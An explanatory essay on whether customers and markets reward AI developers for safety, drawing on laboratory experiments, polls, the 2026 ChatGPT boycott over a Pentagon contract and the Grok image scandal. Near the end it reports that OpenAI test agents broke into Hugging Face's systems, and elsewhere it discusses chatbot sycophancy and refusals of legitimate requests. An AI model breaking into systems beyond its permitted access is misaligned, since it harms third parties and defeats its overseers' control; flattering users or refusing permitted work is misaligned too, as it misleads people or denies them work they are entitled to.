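Dulleck and colleagues compared reputation with liability, verifiability and competition in a laboratory market that worked like a repair shop. Groups of four sellers and four customers, drawn from 936 students, traded for 16 rounds. In each round, each customer's problem was equally likely to be serious or minor, and only the seller learned which. An expensive repair cost the seller 6 points and always worked, while a cheap one cost 2 points and fixed only minor problems. If the repair worked, the customer earned 10 points minus the price.

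The researchers switched each of the four remedies on or off, which gave 16 versions of the market. With liability, sellers had to fix the problem. With verifiability, they could charge only for the repair they had done. With reputation, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but they did not hear how those sellers had treated others. With competition, customers could compare all four sellers' prices and choose a seller.

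Liability made by far the largest difference. In the versions without reputation or competition, customers and sellers obtained less than 20 per cent of the possible gains from trade without liability and more than 80 per cent with it. Trade took place about half the time without liability and more than 80 per cent of the time with it. Verifiability had no significant effect, and reputation had little effect on the market's efficiency. Competition lowered prices and got almost everyone to trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often did cheap repairs that did not fix the problem.

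The detection probability in this market was high by the standards of AI safety. A seller who always did the cheap repair would let down about half of his customers, and they would know at once from their earnings. But everyone knew that trading would end after round 16, so a purely selfish seller had no reason to be honest in the last round. In theory, without competition, this would remove the incentive in every earlier round too, and Dulleck and colleagues expected reputation to do little there. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about markets with a short future than about a company that expects to trade for decades under press scrutiny.

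In other experiments, reputation improved outcomes. Dulleck and colleagues report that Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2007) found that reputation made a market for experience goods more efficient, and that competition improved it further. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved the service customers received, while letting customers diagnose the problem themselves did not. Ratings address poor communication among customers by pooling their experiences, but they cannot reveal a lapse that no customer notices, such as a developer no longer checking its logs.

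Erlei's own results on liability and verifiability match those of Dulleck and colleagues. With human sellers, liability increased efficiency but verifiability did not. When language models played both the sellers and the customers, no trade succeeded without a liability rule. Customers and sellers met only once, so the experiments could not test reputation. Erlei notes that real markets enforce liability imperfectly, whereas a laboratory can make it impossible for a seller to break the rule.

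In the version of Dulleck and colleagues' experiment with none of these four remedies, 27 per cent of sellers still provided the right repair in all 16 rounds, although cheating would have paid better. Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty, which is too pessimistic for these sellers and may be for some AI developers. But customers still need a way to tell which sellers are honest.

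### When one company's failure hurts the others

A careless firm can damage other firms' reputations as well as its own. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models groups in which outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly. Outsiders therefore judge each member partly by the group's past conduct, and newcomers can suffer for the misconduct of people who left long before. In an extreme case that Klein and Leffler mention, customers cannot tell which firm made a product, so when one firm cuts quality, its competitors bear most of the lost sales.

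Volkswagen's emissions scandal gives an idea of how large these effects can be. In 2015, US regulators announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests. Drivers could not have noticed this while driving, and the first signs came from researchers who measured exhaust on the road. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimated how the scandal affected other German carmakers. They combined a model of demand for cars with a before-and-after comparison between those carmakers and manufacturers the scandal should not have affected. They estimated that buyers valued the other German companies' cars $2,057 less on average, and that those companies' annual sales were 34.6 per cent lower than they would have been without the scandal.

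The buyers may have been reasonable, because companies that share suppliers, engineers and a type of engine might also be hiding the same problem. AI developers also train their models in similar ways, and customers cannot see the safety practices of any of them. Trout warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, would damage the whole industry's reputation. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in presenting insurance as the answer, but Anthropic gave its investors a similar warning about an incident at any frontier developer.

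Shared blame weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose there is a one in five chance each year that another developer's accident will end every developer's premium. A careful developer can then expect to keep its premium for less time, which has the same effect as lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.72. At q = 0.5, the premium needed to keep it careful rises from 0.22 to 0.78. This shared risk gives developers a reason to worry about each other's conduct, but each would rather have the others pay for the precautions.

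The German carmakers' losses may not be a good guide to AI, however. A car buyer who distrusted German engineering could buy a Toyota. Customers who distrust all AI developers would have to give up the technology, which may be very expensive for businesses that have built it into their work. They might instead switch from the developer that failed to one they think is safer, which would increase the reward for being careful. But a company that claimed to have better practices only after its rival's accident would have trouble convincing them.

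## Do people who worry about AI safety choose accordingly?

A developer loses business over careless safety practices only if customers who hear about them care enough to leave. Polls in 2026 found that most Americans worried about AI and distrusted the companies that build it. But people who worried about AI used it almost as often as people who didn't.

### Worry and use

In October 2026, the polling company YouGov reported that 89 per cent of US adults had at least one concern about using AI. Of these, 55 per cent used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 61 per cent of those who had no concerns, according to Search Engine Journal. If the worried 89 per cent used AI as much as the others, weekly use among all adults would rise by only about five percentage points. Even this small gap is uncertain, because a poll of 1,000 adults would include only about 110 people without concerns, and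 the margin of error on their 61 per cent would be about nine points either way. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* describes a similar situation in Britain, where half the public uses AI every week.

However, having at least one concern is a low bar. The most common concern was privacy and security (63 per cent), followed by people relying too much on AI (53 per cent), lack of trust in AI companies (48 per cent) and unreliable answers (46 per cent). People who worry only about unreliable answers are therefore counted together with people who fear a catastrophe.

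People's overall opinion of AI is much more closely related to how often they use it. YouGov also asked whether AI's effect on society had been positive or negative:

| Use of AI | Mostly or very positive | Mostly or very negative |
|---|---|---|
| At least weekly | 52% | 22% |
| Monthly, but not weekly | 25% | 42% |
| Less than monthly | 10% | 61% |
| Never | 6% | 75% |

These figures could mean that people who think AI is bad for society avoid it, or that people come to like AI by using it. YouGov's Rishad Dsouza cautioned that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

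Americans' use of chatbots has grown despite their worry about AI. In both 2023 and June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* reports that the share of US adults who had ever used a chatbot rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026.

King's College London reported that over 40 per cent of people were limiting their use of AI. But using every chatbot less takes business from careful and careless developers alike. Most people who avoid chatbots altogether seem to do so from lack of interest rather than in protest. In Pew's survey, 60 per cent of non-users gave lack of interest as their reason, The Next Web (2026) reported.

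### Why worried people keep using AI

Users may care about safety despite these figures. One reason they might not act on that concern is that they see no safer alternative. Suppose a woman values her chatbot at $300 a year. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that its developer will leak her conversations, which would cost her $500, and she thinks other developers are just as risky. Her expected loss is $50, so she keeps using the chatbot even though she worries. If she values the trouble of switching at $20, she will leave only for a developer whose chance of a leak she puts below 6 per cent. If news made her double her estimate for every developer, she would worry more but still wouldn't switch.

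Many people may distrust all developers about equally. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 45 per cent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent had little and 3 per cent had a lot. In a CNN poll from May, reported by WHIO, 69 per cent had little or no trust in AI companies to act in their users' interests. Both questions were about AI companies as a group, so the answers do not show whether people think some are more careful than others. If they don't, their distrust gives them no reason to prefer one developer to another, and a developer gains nothing from them by being more careful than its rivals.

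People may also worry about harms that their own choices cannot change. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports on an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. At least 7 per cent of respondents therefore held both opinions, and the true overlap could be much larger. In the same poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and cancelling a subscription would do almost nothing to protect a person from that.

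Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worries that self-driving trucks will take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The article describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about 8 in 10 people thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

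Other polls also suggest that people expect more protection from rules than from their own purchases. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults in which 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Most also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 per cent would make companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems.

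Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that a large majority of AI users support slowing AI development. People can consistently use a product and want stricter rules for it. A driver can support tighter exhaust limits for all cars and still drive to work, since the air would be no cleaner if she alone took the bus. But her support for the limits doesn't give carmakers a commercial reason to build cleaner cars, and support for AI regulation doesn't reward careful developers either.

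Polls can also understate worry. *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, lists apathy and resignation among the reasons some people give for not being concerned. The unconcerned 11 per cent in YouGov's poll may include people who have given up worrying.

### Experiments that make people choose

To tell indifference from a lack of alternatives, researchers can offer people a safer product and see whether they take it. Economists often do this with a discrete choice experiment. Participants see several versions of a product, pick one, and then repeat the task with new versions. From the choices, researchers estimate how much weight people give to each feature. In a simple version, the appeal of a chatbot is

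appeal = a × (1 if it has the safety feature, 0 if not) − b × price

and the probability of choosing chatbot A over chatbot B is

1/(1 + e^−(appeal of A − appeal of B))

Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.1 per dollar. If two chatbots cost the same and only one has the safety feature, 69 per cent of people choose the one with the feature. If that chatbot costs $8 more, half of people choose it, so the feature is worth $8 (a divided by b) to a typical participant.

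*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a discrete choice experiment on AI used in medicine, finance and education, with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. The features were 11 principles that an earlier review had found in published AI ethics guidelines: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, privacy, beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity, and solidarity.

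Overall, participants cared most about privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency, and relatively little about sustainability and solidarity. Non-maleficence, the principle that covers safety and security, was not among the top three. Preferences varied by country and by use, although the sample averaged only about 200 people per country.

Carroll and colleagues then sorted participants into four groups by their preferences. The largest, 47 per cent of the sample, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility, which covers accountability and liability. The researchers call this group "ethically disengaged" and take the result as support for regulatory oversight. That seems plausible, since these people apparently wanted somebody to answer for any harm but did not themselves want to compare products on ethics.

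An average can hide a split like this. In the chatbot example, about 68 per cent of people would choose the safer chatbot at an equal price, whether everybody cared equally about safety or 47 per cent gave it no weight and the rest gave it a weight of 1.7. But the split would help a developer that charged more for safety. If the safer chatbot cost $15 more, it would attract 38 per cent of people with the split, compared with 33 per cent if everybody cared equally. The average level of concern therefore matters less to a careful developer than whether some customers care a great deal.

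Carroll and colleagues are optimistic about the customers who do care. They argue that voluntary ethics guidelines have changed little because companies had no commercial reason to follow them, and that user preferences could give them one. They cite several studies in which people who perceived an AI system as ethical trusted it more or were more inclined to use it. But those studies measured what people perceived and intended. A developer might be able to improve those perceptions through advertising, without changing its practices.

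The 11 principles also describe AI systems more than the companies that make them. Non-maleficence comes closest to safety practices because it includes security, precaution and prevention. But someone who prefers a system that avoids harm may not prefer a developer that pays for six weeks of extra testing. Everyone prefers less harm when they give up nothing for it, but the testing might delay a feature that users want.

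A larger experiment also leaves safety practices out of its listed features. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a plan to ask about 5,000 US adults to choose between hypothetical AI assistants ten times each, with the option of choosing none. The assistants differ in features such as monthly fee, performance, access conditions and type of provider, and half of the participants can also choose an assistant from a public body. If participants prefer the public assistant, it may be because they expect a public body to be more careful, but they could also have other reasons.

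A direct test would have participants choose between two assistants that give the same answers and differ only in their developers' safety practices, such as whether outsiders test the models before release. It would work best if participants spent their own money and had a reason to believe what they were told about those practices.

### Why hypothetical answers are weak evidence

Companies sometimes survey people about what they would pay for safer technology, or whether better protection would change what they use. The answers are weak evidence of demand because someone who says he would pay $5 more a month doesn't have to do it. The question also reminds respondents of a risk they might not think about when choosing a chatbot, and they may give the answer that sounds responsible. A company that sells protection also has an interest in finding that people want it.

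F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) has several of these weaknesses. The company, which sells security software, surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain and asked those who did not use chatbots whether a strong security guarantee would change their minds. Of the 73 who said they did not trust chatbots and did not also say they had no need for them, 25 per cent, or about 18 people, said it would make them more likely to use one, which did not commit them to doing so.

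The survey's negative answers are more believable because they do not help F-Secure sell anything. Just over half of all non-users said they would stay away even with the guarantee. The figure was 70 per cent among the 73 people who mentioned distrust and 51 per cent among the 72 who saw no need for chatbots but did not mention distrust. This 19-point difference is uncertain because the groups are small, and its margin of error is almost 16 points. If the difference is real, it may be because a guarantee is another claim from a company, and the people who most want reassurance are the least likely to believe it.

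F-Secure also found that people often don't act on a concern even when they could. About 90 per cent of users said checking a chatbot's answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 30 per cent checked regularly. Users have no way to make a similar check on how well a developer monitors its models.

### What people did about privacy

Researchers have used real choices to test what people do about online privacy. This is a useful comparison with AI safety because consumers also can't verify how a company handles personal data, even after using its product.

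In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) studied a project that offered MIT undergraduates $100 each in bitcoin. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them free pizza in return. The pizza made students more willing to hand over real addresses, even if they had said that they cared about privacy. Students also chose a digital wallet for the bitcoin, and the order of the wallets on the screen affected how private a wallet they chose. Reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection made students less likely to avoid surveillance.

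AI developers can likewise offer something free, a convenient default and soothing words about safety. A free chatbot is worth much more than a slice of pizza. The pizza result is also relevant to diffuse harm, because the students gave away their friends' information as well as their own.

Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2011) found more encouraging results in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*. Participants bought batteries and a sex toy from online shops, using a search engine that could display a simple privacy rating next to each shop. People who saw the ratings tended to buy from shops that protected privacy better, and some paid more to do so, about 60 cents (4 per cent) on a $15 purchase.

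A small premium can be worth a lot to a company with many customers. If all of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million paying customers paid 4 per cent more for safety, or 80 cents on a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would earn nearly $1 billion more a year. This calculation is optimistic because the shoppers were protecting their own privacy, whereas much of a developer's safety work protects other people.

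The two studies are compatible. People gave up privacy easily when protecting it took effort or meant missing out on something, but they paid extra for it when a rating made shops easy to compare. This suggests that some of the gap between worry and behaviour comes from how companies present the choice. However, the search engine based its ratings on the shops' published privacy policies, so a shop that broke its promises could have earned the same premium as one that kept them.

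### What users reward when they can notice it

Some safety problems show up in a chatbot's answers, so users can react to them without a rating. One is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It could lead people to make bad decisions, and many observers fear that developers will make chatbots more sycophantic because users enjoy it.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants. Each participant faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot. Even the ordinary chatbot was biased towards the user. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported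 the participant's initial leaning. The gap was 59 points for the more sycophantic chatbot.

After each decision, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted to use it again for a later decision. Their answers could affect which chatbot they got, so they had a reason to answer honestly. They found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were less willing to use it again. The evidence on ratings is strong, because differences that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time if the two chatbots were equally good. The evidence on willingness to use it again is weaker, because a difference that large could arise by chance up to 10 per cent of the time.

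In this case, what users wanted seems to have matched what was good for them. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made participants more accurate. Although it was biased toward agreeing with them, on average it also moved their decisions away from their initial leanings, apparently because it gave them useful information as well. The more sycophantic version did less of this. Participants did not need to know how a developer had trained either chatbot, because they could judge the advice themselves.

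Conlon and Schwardmann also compared their ordinary chatbot with 54 other models from eight companies and found that its level of sycophancy was typical. They found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. They suggest that existing models may already provide close to the amount of validation users like best, which would give developers little reason to add more.

Developers may also have little reason to reduce sycophancy. The experiment did not offer a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so it did not test whether users would reward a developer for making its chatbot blunter than its rivals'. Conlon and Schwardmann cite another study, by Sun and Wang (2026), in which people trusted an AI system more when it agreed with them without flattering them. Participants in the experiment also used the chatbots for only a few decisions, whereas someone who confides in a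 chatbot every night for a year might come to value its approval more than its advice.

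## What have users done when a developer's conduct made news?

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could judge a chatbot by its advice, but news about a developer often concerns conduct that users can't see in a chatbot's answers. Few users would have noticed any difference in ChatGPT after OpenAI's contract with the US military in February 2026, yet the contract led to a boycott large enough to appear in measurements of app use.

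### The ChatGPT boycott

The events began with a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude had been the only model of its kind approved for classified military systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to end the company's contract, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the terms. On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth then said he was designating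 the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified network, under a contract worth up to $200 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement contained the same limits on surveillance and weapons that Anthropic had demanded. Many people doubted this, and some called him an opportunist because he had supported Anthropic's position before signing. A Reddit post telling people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Other users published guides to moving from ChatGPT to Claude.

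According to Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026), a campaign called QuitGPT had already been running since January. On 3 March, its supporters demonstrated outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The campaign claimed that week that more than 2.5 million people had joined the boycott. That total included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT, or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), so it would include someone who shared a post but kept using ChatGPT.

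The participants also had grievances unrelated to the contract's terms. Axios reported that some cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political fund supporting Trump. The boycott is evidence that users will act when they disapprove of a developer, but only part of their disapproval concerned the harm its systems might do.

### What the first figures measured

The most widely quoted figure comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. It estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before, as Lee reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026). If 1,000 people had deleted the app on Friday, 3,950 would have deleted it on Saturday. Lee does not give the number of people, so we cannot tell from the percentage whether OpenAI lost thousands of users or millions.

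Over the previous 30 days, the average day-over-day change in uninstalls had been 9 per cent. This average can be positive even when uninstalls are not growing overall. If they rose from 100 to 150 one day and fell back to 100 the next, the changes would be plus 50 per cent and minus 33 per cent, which average about 8 per cent. A comparison over a longer period is more useful. From 28 February to 3 March, average daily uninstalls were three times the average for the previous 30 days.

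Claude's US downloads rose 37 per cent on Friday and another 51 per cent on Saturday, slightly more than doubling in two days. ChatGPT's rose 14 per cent on Friday, then fell 13 per cent on Saturday and 5 per cent on Sunday, ending about 6 per cent below Thursday's level. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions also rose by about 60 per cent over Friday and Saturday.

The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less than the number deleting it. Daily US users of the app fell 13 per cent on Saturday and 5 per cent on Sunday, about 17 per cent in total. But the number was only 2 per cent below the previous week's level, so most of the drop was probably the normal weekend lull, when fewer people are working or studying. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

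Claude's growth looked dramatic partly because it started from a small base. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so if just 1 per cent of ChatGPT's mobile users had switched to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60 per cent.

### What the boycott could have cost OpenAI

At the time, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users. Even if everyone QuitGPT counted had left, OpenAI would have lost about 0.28 per cent of those users.

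Alberto estimated how a much larger boycott, in which 10 million people leave, would affect revenue. If 5 per cent of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions, worth $10 million a month. He put the loss at 0.33 per cent of the company's 2026 revenue target of about $30 billion. The correct figure is 0.4 per cent, since $10 million a month is $120 million a year.

The result depends heavily on how many of those leaving had been paying:

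| Who leaves | Lost revenue per month | Share of a $30 billion year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million people, 5% of them paying | $10 million | 0.4% |
| 2.5 million people, 5% of them paying | $2.5 million | 0.1% |
| 2.5 million people, all paying | $50 million | 2% |

The last row is an upper limit for QuitGPT's claimed total, because many of the people it counted had only made a pledge or shared a post. If the boycott cost OpenAI $10 million a month, it would take 20 months to match the Pentagon contract's maximum value of $200 million. At $50 million a month, it would take four. Managers could reasonably consider a loss of that size when deciding whether to sign a similar contract, even though it would hardly affect OpenAI's overall finances.

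### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI responded before it knew how much money it would lose. On Monday 2 March, Altman wrote to employees, in a message he later published, that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He had already asked a senior Pentagon official to rework the contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on new wording but had not yet signed it.

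The original contract had restricted the use of "private information". The new wording also covered personal data bought from commercial brokers, such as records of people's movements, web browsing and spending. It prohibited using such data to deliberately track or surveil Americans. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services unless the two sides modified the contract again.

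OpenAI faced pressure from others besides its customers. Critics doubted that the contract protected civil liberties, and Altman tried to answer thousands of questions on X. He apologized first to his employees and planned an all-staff meeting for the next day. These events don't show whether OpenAI would have changed the contract if its users had complained but stayed. The speed of the change suggests that complaints and the prospect of further losses mattered more than money already lost, since few subscriptions would have come up for renewal in three days.

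The change was also limited, since OpenAI kept the contract and the new wording ruled out only intentional surveillance. Users' response to a public decision had won them a promise they could not verify, because they have no way to check what happens on a classified network.

### Did the shift last?

The reaction lasted longer than one weekend. Huang's *State of AI 2026*, also published by Sensor Tower, reports that weekly ChatGPT uninstalls peaked between 9 and 15 March at about three times their average. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, but the gap was still much narrower in June than before the boycott.

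Apptopia, another company that estimates app use, publishes monthly figures in a series called *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). These are the two apps' shares of US daily users among seven leading chatbot apps:

| Month in 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | About 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

Claude's share jumped by about six percentage points in March, but ChatGPT's decline hardly accelerated. ChatGPT lost about three points in February, almost all of them before the Pentagon deal, and about three more in March, so some of Claude's gain must have come from other apps. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, had already reported that ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year to January. That is an average of 2 points a month, compared with 2.4 points a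 month from January to April.

Claude was also growing before the dispute for reasons unrelated to military contracts. Anthropic had advertised it during the Super Bowl and mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Apptopia attributed Claude's rise mainly to product improvements and app-install campaigns, not to support for Anthropic's stand against the government. Huang reported that Anthropic's first-quarter advertising spending was nearly 13 times what it had been a year earlier.

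Uninstalls of ChatGPT quadrupled the day after the Pentagon announcement. Advertising for Claude could explain why people tried Claude, but it doesn't easily explain those uninstalls. Tom Grant, Apptopia's head of research, described the growth in Claude's daily users in March as "a step function, not a trend line". One would expect a sudden jump after a news event, though a successful product launch could also cause one.

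Many people who started using Claude also kept ChatGPT. In May, 65.8 per cent of Claude's US app users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3 per cent in January. Apptopia concluded from this that Claude was not taking consumers from ChatGPT, which seems too strong. Claude's daily users had increased twelvefold since the start of the year. If the percentages apply to daily users, the number of people using Claude but not ChatGPT rose nearly tenfold, although some of them may never have used ChatGPT.

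In July, Apptopia reported that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT in the 30 days after the download than in the 30 days before. In the other three pairs of chatbot apps it examined, people spent more time in the app they already had after downloading the second one. This suggests that Claude replaced some of these users' time in ChatGPT, but that most of them were far from switching completely.

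By August, Claude's share of US daily users was 14.4 per cent. Its daily users had fallen 12.4 per cent from their June peak, and its downloads were 57 per cent below March's, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). The August share is not strictly comparable with the shares in the table because Apptopia had added Meta AI to the group of apps, which lowers every other app's share. Even so, Claude kept most of its gains for at least five months after the boycott.

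ChatGPT kept growing worldwide and passed 1 billion monthly users in May, although its share of the world market had fallen to 46.4 per cent by the end of that month (Mehta, *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time*, 2026). OpenAI could lose many customers to rivals and still have more than before, because so many people were using chatbots for the first time. QuitGPT was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June (Caswell, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, 2026).

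### Two events that users could more easily miss

Anthropic weakened one of its safety commitments in the same week that people praised it for its principles. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards it intends to apply as its models become more capable. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, three days before the company lost its Pentagon contract, and dropped the pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

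This change concerned a developer's willingness to delay its work for safety, which is more central to its safety practices than its choice of military customers. Four days after the change took effect, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Its new users may not have known about the change, or they may have thought the refusal to help with surveillance mattered more. The policy also introduced regular risk reports, so a well-informed user might not have considered it worse overall. The download figures cannot show which of these explanations apply, and the Pentagon dispute would have hidden any small reaction to the policy.

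The second event caused actual damage. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, which are AIs that carry out tasks with little supervision, when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents a few days later.

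The figures that followed show no boycott on the scale of March's. *GenAI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), Apptopia's brief for July, reported flat or falling figures for the major US chatbot apps other than Meta AI. In August, daily users across the leading apps, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, fell 3.4 per cent. But this was the third monthly fall in a row, so the decline had started before the attack. Apptopia considered whether an anti-AI backlash had reached the apps, but it meant a backlash mainly about data centres.

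ChatGPT's worldwide audience grew over the same months, so new users outnumbered any who left because of the break-in. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February, and the share of paying customers in its later investor presentation implies a total of about 1.2 billion.

None of these comparisons has a control group, so they cannot isolate the effect of the break-in or the boycott. ChatGPT might have had even more users in August if the break-in had never happened. Claude might have grown quickly in March without the Pentagon dispute. Google's chatbot, Gemini, offers a rough comparison because Google had no part in the dispute. Its US downloads rose 9 per cent on 28 February, compared with a usual daily change of 2 per cent and a rise of 51 per cent for Claude. But people leaving ChatGPT could also have chosen Gemini, so its figures do not show what would have happened without the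 boycott.

### A scandal that came with more downloads

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had the opposite experience to ChatGPT. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to make them look undressed. Many of the pictures were of women who had not consented, and some were of children. Governments around the world condemned the company (Chan, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, 2026).

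Grok climbed the app rankings while critics were calling on Apple and Google to remove it, according to Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings*. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026) estimates that Grok had about 7 million downloads from Apple's app store in January, putting it among the store's ten most downloaded apps worldwide for the first time. Blacker's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), using Apptopia data, reports that Grok's share of daily US chatbot users rose from 12 per cent in December to a record 15.2 per cent in January. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) gives higher Apptopia figures for the same months, 14 per cent and 17.8 per cent. Both pairs show Grok's share growing by more than three percentage points in the month of the scandal.

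Some people may have downloaded Grok because of the scandal, either because they wanted to make such images or because they had seen Grok's name in the news. Others may have liked its other features. Grok had been growing quickly throughout 2025, when its US share rose from under 2 per cent, so the scandal cannot account for most of its success. The people in the photographs were harmed, but those who did not use Grok could not punish xAI by leaving.

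### When restrictions drive users away

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. Downloads of the app then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Social Media Today's summary of figures from the data company AppMagic. Social Media Today linked the decline to xAI's restrictions on images.

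It is plausible but uncertain that news of the developer's conduct drove users away from Grok. Grok's share of US daily users did not fall until March, two months after the first restriction, and Claude was growing rapidly by then. The proportion of Grok users who also used Claude nearly tripled between the start of the year and May. By June, Grok had 28.2 per cent fewer daily US users than in April. Some people may have left because they had found a better product, and others because the novelty had worn off.

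Even so, Grok's decline raises the possibility that users punish a developer for preventing harm. Users notice a refusal or a missing feature at once, but they rarely notice the harm it prevented. Suppose a chatbot refuses 100 requests for help with hacking, 95 of them from people with legitimate purposes. Those 95 people have a reason to try a rival, while the people the other five would have attacked never find out that they benefited.

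Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is a possible second case, but the available figures do not establish that refusals drove people away. Users would have had a reason to leave if the model refused too many harmless requests. Claude's daily US users fell by 12.4 per cent between June and August, but the leading chatbot apps as a group, excluding Copilot, had also lost 13.9 per cent of their daily users since a peak in May. In August, Claude lost users twice as fast as the group, by 7 per cent compared with 3.4 per cent. Apptopia did not report why they left, and the figures cover only the mobile app.

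### What made the Pentagon deal easy to punish

OpenAI announced the deal itself, so users learned of it without a leak or an accident. They could understand why surveillance and autonomous weapons might be dangerous without knowing how a language model works. Responsibility was clear, because one company had signed the contract and another had just refused similar work. The company that refused sold a close substitute, which people could install in a few minutes. Alberto quotes the historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, who argued that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, with a clear target and good alternatives. Bregman's examples were the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023.

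Most careless safety practices lack at least one of these features. A developer would not announce that it had stopped checking its logs, and few customers could judge whether the change mattered. The Hugging Face break-in was public and OpenAI was responsible for it, but the failure happened during a technical test. Users also had no obvious alternative, because no rival was known for refusing to run such tests. Anthropic's policy change was public too, but users had to know what the company had promised before to understand its significance.

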